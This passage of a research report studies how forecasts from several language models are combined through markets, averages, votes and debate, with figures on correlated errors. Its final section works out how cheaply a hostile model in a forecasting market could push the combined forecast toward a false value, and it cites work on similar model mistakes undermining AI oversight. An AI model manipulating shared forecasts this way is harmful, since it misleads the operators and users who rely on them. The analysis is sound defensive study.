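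People have similar difficulties. Galanis cites experiments in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. He also cites Page and Siemroth, who found that prices in 664 experimental markets reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

### Asset markets and double auctions

Language models do much better when all traders have the same information. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a type of market in which human traders often produce bubbles. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share paid 0.4 or 1 with equal probability and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, each share was worth 14. The average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout. Every trader could work this out from the instructions.

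Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. The mean squared gap between the price and the asset's fundamental value of 14 was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o, 17.3 for Grok-2 and 26.4 for GPT-3.5. It was 430 for the average price across 19 human markets. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a bubble in the other. These results show that some models can calculate a value and stick to it, but they don't test whether trading pools private information, because no trader had any.

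Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, studied a market in which traders do have private information. Each of eleven buyers had a private maximum price, and each of eleven sellers had a private minimum, with limits ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. They traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers until someone accepts one. Economic theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00, although no trader knows enough to calculate this. In a 1962 experiment, Vernon Smith found that people get close to the predicted price within a few rounds. The table shows results from the fifth and final round for his traders and for three models, with the models' results averaged over ten runs. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage.

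| Traders | Trades | Mean price | Price spread | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the theoretical result and was the only one whose prices steadily converged. Copies of GPT-5.4 often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of turns before making a deal. Struski and colleagues note that such slow price changes could be mistaken for collusion. Galanis used an automated market maker, so a shortage of trading partners can't explain the failures in his experiment.

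### Inferring evidence or sharing it

Each trade gives the other models only a price, and they have to interpret it by considering what the trader might have known. They don't need to do this if they get the same evidence as plain text. An operator that runs all the models can put the three facts from Galanis's experiment into a single prompt, and then even the very hard version only requires counting yeses. Galanis didn't test this, and real documents are longer and less clear than three facts. Still, an operator that can share the evidence has little reason to make models deduce it from prices, and if it also wants them to bet, it can share the evidence first.

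Models can't always share information directly, because they may belong to competing companies or hold confidential documents. The comments in Galanis's experiment also show that models competing for profit may not disclose their information. An operator can then make the inference easier by splitting the question into separate markets. If each country's sales have their own market, a model that has the figure can move that price to 0 or 1 without interpreting anyone else's trades, and a program can combine the results. This also works for the merger, where the price in a single market can stay at 0.5. The operator has to know which facts matter and be able to settle the market on each one, and its maximum loss grows with the number of markets.

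## Models that make the same mistakes

Traders can learn from one another when each holds a different fact. Language models that answer the same question often have less to learn from one another, because they were trained on much the same text, and when one is wrong the others tend to be wrong in the same way. No pooling method can correct an error that every model makes. If ten models all assign an event a probability of 0.8, the mean, median and logarithmic pool of their forecasts are all 0.8, and none of them has a reason to move a market's price away from 0.8.

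Averaging forecasts improves on the models' average Brier score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, so it helps only to the extent that the forecasts differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a similar identity holds for the logarithmic score. Strong models may disagree very little. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047, while the models' individual scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546.

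### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose that N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by N²:

Var(average error) = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

The average of M independent forecasters would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

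M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With N = 10 and r = 0.7, the effective number is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, or about 1.43, so even a thousand such forecasters are equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

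| Correlation r | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula describes an equal-weight average, so it is only a proxy for a market, where a trader's influence depends on its budget, the trading order and what the others learn from the price. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated the chance of yes by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14 on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging the three leaves a bias of 0.11, whatever r is.

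Copies of one model have correlated errors even if each copy answers independently. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this to differences in how hard the questions are. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. One copy is right 65% of the time overall, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.23. With many copies, the majority is right on nearly all of the easier questions and wrong on nearly all of the harder ones, so its accuracy levels off near 70%.

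### A market of honest copies

Begin and colleagues tested an LMSR market in which every trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies followed the heuristic betting rule described earlier, which bases stakes on the gap between a copy's confidence and the price. Each copy was told to find the truth and bet on it, and kept its winnings over 50 questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer.

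In markets that also contained hostile traders, the errors of honest copies had a correlation of 0.70. Adding copies did not help in markets where all the traders were honest.

| Copies | Accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% | | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 0.67 | 1.5 |

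In the paper's main comparison, a market of ten copies was 67.6% accurate and a single copy was 70.2% accurate. The market's figure has a margin of 5.2 points, so the difference doesn't show that the market did harm. The 67.6% may also be a labelling error, because the paper gives the same figure and margin for a market with one hostile trader. Two other runs with ten honest copies gave 68.0% and 70.4%. The safest conclusion is that the market was no better than a single copy. Letting winnings accumulate probably couldn't help, because copies of one model have no lasting differences in skill that their budgets could reflect.

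Begin and colleagues also had four small models from different families answer separately. Two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. For two different models the average was 0.40.

### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers and then to favor answers that people or other models prefer. One method for the second step, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after this step.

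| Model | Correlation before and after DPO | Accuracy before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56, 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47, 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18, 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The Princeton result is the least informative, because the model was close to guessing before DPO and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The Tulu results are stronger evidence that DPO raises the correlation. Begin and colleagues also tested temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54.

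These tests compare copies of the same model, so they indicate that DPO makes a model's answers more repetitive, not that it makes separate developers' models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come closer to testing for shared mistakes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They trained three small open models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and used each with two prompt formats, which gave them six judges. The average correlation among the judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This result doesn't contradict the Tulu comparison, because the training lasted only 100 steps and used GRPO rather than DPO.

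The experiments of Begin and colleagues were also limited to models with at most 70 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. TruthfulQA may exaggerate the correlation, because models can pick up the same misconceptions from the same training text.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Shared errors also appear on ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two public leaderboards with 349 and 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even after controlling for those similarities. *Great Models Think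 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found the same pattern in more recent models when they asked them to judge which of two responses was better. The three frontier models in the table are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
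|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number does not measure how good the forecasters are, and the panel with the highest number was not the most accurate. On a second benchmark, which covers safety, the mixed panel did beat the three frontier models, 71.3% to 68.0%.

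Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the rise with capability, since accurate models will all be marked wrong on the questions where the key is wrong. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong and each model independently erred on 4% of the questions, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46.

Forecasting has a similar complication. Spiro reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By this definition, two forecasters who correctly give every coin flip a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from chance events that no forecaster could have predicted.

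Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are independent. All three could be wrong on anywhere from none of the questions to a quarter of them. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models were all wrong on the same question. This happened on 5.2% of a set of math problems, so no vote among the models could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. The rate also depends on the question format. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions, all the models were wrong on ten of them.

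### How betting treats copies

Betting can give more weight to an error that copies of a model share, because each copy usually starts with its own budget. Suppose nine copies of model A give a probability of 0.8 and one copy of model B gives 0.2. Each copy starts with $100 and bets by the Kelly rule, so the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by budget. The copies give these same forecasts on three questions in a row, and the answer is no each time.

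| Question | Plain average of the ten forecasts | Market price | Market price if A enters only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

On the first question, the market is exactly as wrong as the plain average. But because the price is so wrong, B's budget grows from $100 to $308. It would have grown to $160 if A had entered only once. By the third question, the price is on the right side of 50%. This correction happens only if questions resolve in time and A keeps making the same kind of error. If the first answer had been yes, B would have had only $27 left.

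The payments also reward variety among new entrants. A trader that agrees with the price has nothing to gain from betting, so an owner who wants a profit has a reason to enter a model that is accurate where the existing ones are not. In an LMSR with ample budgets, extra copies of A don't push the price beyond 0.8, but they make it more likely that a copy of A trades last and sets the final forecast. If nine copies of A and one other model each traded once in random order, a copy of A would trade last nine times out of ten. Traders that learn from the price can distort it more if they treat each copy's trade as new evidence. For example, three copies that have read the same document, which justifies a forecast of 0.8, would push the price from 0.5 to 0.98.

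An operator that knows which traders are copies can make them share one budget. In the Kelly example, this gives the prices in the last column. A shared budget doesn't help when different models make the same error and none dissents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Neither weighting votes by accuracy nor using a standard method for estimating judges' error rates closed more than 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli didn't test betting, but stakes that only reweight the same answers have the same limitation.

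### Making errors more different

Begin and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the correlation. They gave ten copies of Llama different roles (such as skeptic or domain expert), ran copies at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8, and used models from different families.

| Change | Correlation before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Different roles | 0.60, 0.44 | 70.4%, 73.2% |
| Different temperatures | 0.60, 0.45 | 70.4%, 66.0% |
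| Different families | 0.68, 0.40 | Models answered separately |

The margins on the accuracy figures are 3.5 to 5.9 points, so neither change in accuracy is reliable. Very high temperatures do clearly reduce accuracy. With every copy at a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but single-copy accuracy fell to 61.9%.

Mixing model families requires access to a second model, and the benefit depends on how many copies of each take part. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones only if all ten are different models. With five copies of Llama and five of Qwen, the higher correlations within each family reduce this to about 1.9. The paper's figure for mixing the two is about 2.3, which seems to be based only on pairs from different families.

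Changing the prompt may be an easy substitute for changing the model, but results vary by task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested five open models with two prompt formats each. On one benchmark, a model's answers under the two formats shared fewer errors than answers from different models did. On another, they shared more, with an error correlation 0.19 higher. Retraining a model from a different random seed added only 0.11 to the effective number.

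Mixing models works best when they are about equally good. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from the best model, but 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three of these six models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. But across all 455 trios from a wider pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard benchmark, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the model with the lowest error correlation, Intellect-3, still forecast poorly on questions that prediction markets priced as toss-ups.

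Aitchison and colleagues tested ways to divide five forecasts per question among AI models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On its own, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but the best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Because the winning combination was the best of 101 tried on the same questions, its advantage would probably be smaller on new ones.

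Another approach is to give each copy different evidence. Two copies that read independent reports are less likely to make the same error, though they may still misread both reports in the same way. Experiments by Galanis and by Luo and colleagues gave copies different information, but they measured how well the mechanisms used it, not how much it reduced error correlation. The drawback is that each trader sees less evidence. Luo and colleagues had to train their models so that the stakes favored the informed copy, and Galanis's traders often failed to combine their facts.

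## Measured results against averaging, voting and debate

Markets, averages, votes and debates can all use differences between models' errors. Few experiments compare these methods on language models, and the best evidence about markets still comes from studies of people.

### Markets and polls of people

The largest comparison took place in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to answer a poll. The questions covered 261 events over two seasons. Traders used an order book and competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

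In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the poll forecasts. But the team forecasts beat the market price when the researchers pooled them with a formula that favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. However, team members could collaborate, in groups of up to 15 according to the Penn Almanac, while traders interacted through prices. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing stakes from the effect of letting people talk.

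Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, got around this by taking both measurements from the same people. Each time one of 535 traders in the tournament's market placed an order, the trader also had to state a probability. The data cover 113 yes-or-no questions, open for an average of 102 days, and about 37,000 completed orders. The settings of the pooling formula came from an earlier year. The table adds its steps one at a time. (The published scores count the error on yes and the error on no, which doubles them, so the table halves them.)

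| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of stated probabilities | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.125 |
| Most recent 20%, weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| The same, with log-odds doubled | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the full formula | 0.105 |

The full formula's lead over the price is small, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The average of the formula and the price beat the price alone on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004), so the traders' stated probabilities contained information that their trades hadn't put into the price. A shortage of trading partners doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding the probabilities stated with unmatched orders didn't improve the pool.

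The steps in the table also suggest that the market beats a plain mean because it gives less weight to old forecasts and more to forecasters with good track records. The price beats the mean by 0.028. Dropping old forecasts recovers 0.017 of that, and weighting by track record more than makes up the rest. An operator of language models can avoid stale forecasts by asking all the models again at the same time, and can keep track records without a market.

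Dana and colleagues measured calibration error as the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. In the first half of the time a question was open, the pooled probabilities had a third less calibration error than the market price. In the second half, they had about 60% more and were slightly overconfident, possibly because the formula doubled the log-odds regardless of how soon the question would be resolved. Averaging the pooled probabilities with the price gave the lowest calibration error in both halves.

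This comparison uses the same people and information for the market and the poll, but it favors the poll in one respect. Participants saw the current prices before they stated a probability, so the poll already reflected some of the information in the market's prices. They also had no reason to lie, whereas independent AI services might.

### Pooling models without stakes

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a three-month tournament. According to Talebirad and colleagues, the median beat a no-information benchmark and was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of 925 people. With only 31 questions, the test could rule out a large difference but not a moderate one.

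In an experiment presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, Talebirad and colleagues had three vision models estimate weights and prices. With randomness turned off, the models' median answer beat 68% of individual guesses. For two of the three datasets, they also collected 225 answers per image by varying the randomness and repeating the question, but the larger pool was not significantly more accurate than the three answers. Weighting answers by the models' own token probabilities did not help significantly either. The models gave single numbers rather than probabilities, so the experiment did not test calibration.

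It is hard to compare teams of bots with teams of people on equal terms. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and compared the top ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 of them. Choosing the bots after seeing the results favors them. Each bot can also make many model calls. In a 2025 survey of bot makers, Metaculus found that combining several forecasts was among the best practices, so a ten-bot team's forecast may average forecasts that are already averages.

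Human markets are still hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes leading models as level with people with outstanding forecasting records. But *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it.

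In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared ways of combining forecasts from 15 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models answered questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without web search. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Two of the methods used 160 earlier questions to learn how to combine the forecasts. The last row is a benchmark added in this report.

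| Method | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 | |
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 51.1% |
| Small neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | |

The learned methods clearly improved on the mean, but the mean is a weak baseline here, because answering 50% every time beat the mean, the median and the neural network. The models were badly overconfident about events they knew little about. The mean did better than the median, and the logarithmic pool did worse than both, as one would expect if pulling forecasts toward the middle helped.

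Douven attributes the gains from learning to differences in the models' errors. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less like the others', whether or not those models were accurate, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. A simple formula using only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243, although the search for that formula had already drawn on as many as half of the 94 questions. The formula can't produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, so at least part of its success must come from avoiding extreme probabilities. Negative weights are also common when a regression has 15 closely related inputs and only 160 examples.

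Human traders did better than the models on the 208 questions Douven collected first. The mean of the models' forecasts had twice the Brier penalty of the Manifold price from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. Matching the dates removes most of the traders' advantage in recent news, but they could still look things up.

Training data can also distort a model's record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of the later ones. The average of the five small models had a 36% higher Brier penalty than the average of the ten larger ones across the whole first set, but a 9% higher penalty on the 94 later questions. An operator that let models build up betting budgets on old questions would give the largest budgets to models whose training data contained the answers.

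### Debate

In a debate, models read one another's answers and may revise their own over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats this as Bayesian updating. Each model starts with some weight on every possible answer and draws its reply in proportion to those weights. When it sees another model's reply, it adds weight to that answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and every model initially gives the right one a probability of 60%. On average, 60% of the replies a model reads in a debate are right, so its expected probability after reading them is still 60%. Mean accuracy is then a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. It may rise or fall in a particular debate, but it doesn't tend to improve. If the models' errors are independent, however, a majority vote of nine such models is right 73% of the time.

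The result depends on models counting replies without judging the arguments. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate can raise accuracy. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites both Khan and colleagues, who found that debate can expose factual errors that a single model would repeat, and Pitre and colleagues, who found that social pressure can lead models to settle on a wrong answer. In Galanis's markets, letting traders post comments had no significant effect on accuracy, but those traders were competing for profit.

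Debate also uses more compute than a single vote. Five models that each answer three times produce 15 answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 15. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five answers and 79% with 15. Correlated errors would shrink that difference. The same issue arises for markets, where ten traders over three rounds may need 30 model calls per question.

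### What stakes change

The December 2025 pilot by Todasco also tests whether betting improves forecasts. Three models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether six others would answer questions correctly. In nine runs, they only said yes or no. In another nine, they also started with a million units of a fictional currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions.

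The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). When they bet, their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first of four rounds to 87.2% in the last, compared with 79.4% to 82.3% when they didn't. Predictors saw their results after each round in both conditions, so the bettors appear to have learned more from the same feedback. But the bettors' prompts also described them as expert gamblers and reported their bankroll, so the stakes alone may not explain the difference.

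They only had to learn a simple pattern, since four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting that the strong four would be correct and the weak two wrong would have been right 86% of the time. In its betting runs, Grok always predicted that the strong four would be correct.

Stake size tracked correctness closely:

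| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from timing. The average bankroll grew to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, which raised the average affordable stake from under 7,000 to about 29,000. Predictors could therefore bet the most in the round where they were most accurate. The largest bets were still much more accurate than the last round as a whole, so stakes did carry some information. The pilot can't show whether stakes carried more information than stated probabilities would, because Todasco didn't ask for probabilities. The pilot also had no market price and didn't pool the predictions.

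Luo and colleagues compared stake weights with a plain average on the same models and questions, which is closer to the comparison an operator needs. With four copies of a model, one of which had the relevant document, stake weights raised accuracy from 71.7% to 87.0% but worsened calibration, as described earlier. However, the stakes came from networks trained on resolved questions, while the plain average had no training. Stacking, which learns weights without betting, reached 87.8%. The improvement therefore came from learning which copy was informed. Stakes are one way for services to pass on that knowledge without sharing their internal data.

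Begin and colleagues ran a betting market among ten identical models, and it did no better than a single copy. The models tended to all be right or all be wrong on a question, so a vote among them would probably have done no better. No experiment seems to have compared a market, an average and a vote using the same set of varied models, documents and number of model calls.

### Why profit is a poor measure of skill

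Some benchmarks rank models by their betting profits, which can go wrong. For example, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models search the web and forecast all 104 matches about a day before kickoff. Each model could also bet up to $100 of virtual money per match at real odds. The study's Brier scores add up the errors on a win, a draw and a loss, so they are not comparable with those above.

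| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE of top pick | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.116 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.111 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.068 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.097 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| Betting odds | 0.4688 | | | | |

Claude and Grok forecast equally well, but their returns differed by 28 percentage points. All four models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but they bet differently. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favorite, compared with 5% for Grok. Favorites won more often than their odds implied, so a flat $100 bet on the favorite in every match would have returned 10.0%, almost the same as Grok's result.

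A small forecasting error can make a losing bet look profitable. Suppose a draw has a true probability of 25%, and the odds, after a typical 5% margin for the bookmaker, pay $3.81 for each dollar staked. If a model forecasts 30%, the bet appears to return a 14% profit but loses 5% on average. The same error worsens the model's average yes-or-no Brier score by only 0.0025. A model that bets whenever its forecast exceeds the probability implied by the odds will tend to bet on outcomes whose chances it has overestimated.

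Chance also affects these returns. The return on 104 equal bets at fair even odds has a standard deviation of about 10%. For 73 bets that each win a third of the time, it is about 17%. Claude's loss and Grok's profit are each only about one standard deviation from zero, even before allowing for unequal stakes, which make returns more variable.

The differences in Brier score are also too small to establish a ranking. Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat the market, which is true of the Brier score, but Grok and Claude were slightly ahead of the odds on the logarithmic score. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that reliably detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over a market takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no predictions, and that detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

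Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue for judging forecasters by proper scores because profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Their benchmark records a model's forecast and the market price at the same deadline, then subtracts the model's Brier penalty from the market's. If an event has true probability q, the price is b and the model reports p, the expected result is

(b − q)² − (p − q)².

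Copying the market price earns zero, and reporting q earns the most. Models don't choose their stakes, so they can't improve their scores by betting more on safe events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also cite a 57-day test in which Zhang and colleagues gave six models real money to trade. Every model lost between 16% and 31% on the exchange Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Returns that depend so heavily on the trading venue are a poor measure of forecasting skill.

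Profit carries some information about accuracy over many questions. Dana and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between human traders' earnings and their forecasting accuracy. Profit can also be a proper score if the operator fixes how traders bet. Under Kelly betting at given prices, for example, the logarithm of a trader's budget changes by exactly the difference between the trader's logarithmic score and the market's. But when models choose their own stakes, their wealth can mislead an operator who treats it as a sign of accuracy. If Claude and Grok had each started the World Cup with $1,000, Grok would have finished with 2.3 times as much money as Claude, and so 2.3 times the weight in a budget-weighted average, even though its forecasts were no better.

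### The comparisons side by side

Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows. A dash marks a comparison that has an accuracy result but no calibration figure.

| Study | Mechanism | Baseline | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and colleagues | Market of people | Polls of people | Better than plain mean, worse than weighted team polls | – |
| Dana and colleagues | Market of people | Same people's stated probabilities | Brier 0.114; plain mean 0.142, full formula 0.105 | Worse than full formula early, better late |
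| Talebirad and colleagues | Median of three models | Individual guesses | Better than 68% of guesses | – |
| Douven | Learned weights, 15 models | Plain mean | Brier 0.241; mean 0.313 | – |
| Todasco | Play-money bets | Same models without bets | 81.5%; without bets 79.1% | Larger bets more often right |
| Luo and colleagues | Learned stakes, four copies | Plain average | 87.0%; average 71.7% | ECE 0.098; average 0.023 |
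| Begin and colleagues | LMSR market, ten copies | One copy | 67.6%; one copy 70.2% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Four separate models | Betting odds | Brier 0.471 to 0.483; odds 0.469 | ECE 0.068 to 0.116 |

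## Manipulation by one participant

The traders discussed so far want to make money, even if they make mistakes. A trader's owner may instead want the forecast to be wrong. In an example from Wüthrich, York and Parkes, a climate scientist with ties to construction companies might overstate the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers. The owner of an AI forecasting service could have the same motive, and could open many accounts.

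### The cost of a false forecast

Suppose nine honest models each correctly give an event a probability of 0.8, and the owner of a tenth model wants a lower forecast. The table shows how far the tenth model can lower the forecast and its expected loss.

| Method | Hostile model's action | Combined forecast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Reports 0 | 0.80 | Nothing |
| Linear pool | Reports 0 | 0.72 | Nothing |
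| Logarithmic pool | Reports 0.01 | 0.69 | Nothing |
| Weighted-score wagers, $100 each | Reports 0 | 0.72 | $57.60 |
| LMSR, b = 100 | Moves the price to 0.72 | 0.72 until another model trades | $1.70 |
| LMSR, b = 100 | Moves the price to 0.5 | 0.50 until another model trades | $19.30 |

The median doesn't move because the honest models agree. If their forecasts differed, one hostile report could shift the median to a neighboring forecast, and ten hostile accounts would control it.

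The hostile model pays $47.0 for 138.6 no shares to move the LMSR price to 0.5. These shares have an expected value of $27.7, so its expected loss is $19.3. Another model that still believes 0.8 can then buy yes shares until the price recovers, and expects to gain the same $19.3. The hostile model would have to pay another $47.0 to push the price back down to 0.5.

Small distortions are much cheaper. Moving the price from 0.8 to 0.75 costs an expected 70 cents, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.5, a shift six times as large, costs 28 times as much. Correcting the price can also take more cash than distorting it. Buying enough yes shares to move the price from 0.5 back to 0.8 costs $91.6, almost twice what the hostile model spent.

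The other models also have to correct the price before trading stops. If ten models with ample funds trade once each in random order, the hostile model trades last one time in ten. It can then leave the price at 0.01, at an expected cost of $319. Over many such markets, the final forecast averages about 0.72, no better than the linear pool. An operator can make this attack harder by stopping trading at a random moment or by using the average price over a period instead of the final price.

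With weighted-score wagers, a manipulator with more money can misreport by less. By staking $900 and reporting 0.64, it would get the same forecast of 0.72 at an expected cost of $11.5. Under WALLA, the wagering scheme of Luo and colleagues, if the nine honest models agree and don't expect an attack, none has an advantage to bet on. Each should then stake nothing, and a manipulator with any stake would set the forecast. In practice, the trained networks tend to overstake, which would give the honest models some weight.

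### How a manipulator could improve accuracy

A manipulator's losses are other traders' profits, which can pay for research. Hanson and Oprea's *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) develops this argument by adding a manipulator to a trading model based on one by the economist Albert Kyle.

In Kyle's basic model, one trader knows what an asset is worth, and others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers set the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u that of the unrelated orders. The informed trader's expected profit is σ_vσ_u/2, and the price's expected squared error is σ_v²/2. The error doesn't depend on σ_u because the informed trader places larger orders when there is more unrelated trading to hide them.

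Suppose σ_v is 20 cents and σ_u is 100 shares, so the expected profit is $10. If finding out the value costs $15, nobody will do it. Raising σ_u to 200 shares doubles the expected profit to $20 and makes the research worthwhile, so the price becomes more accurate.

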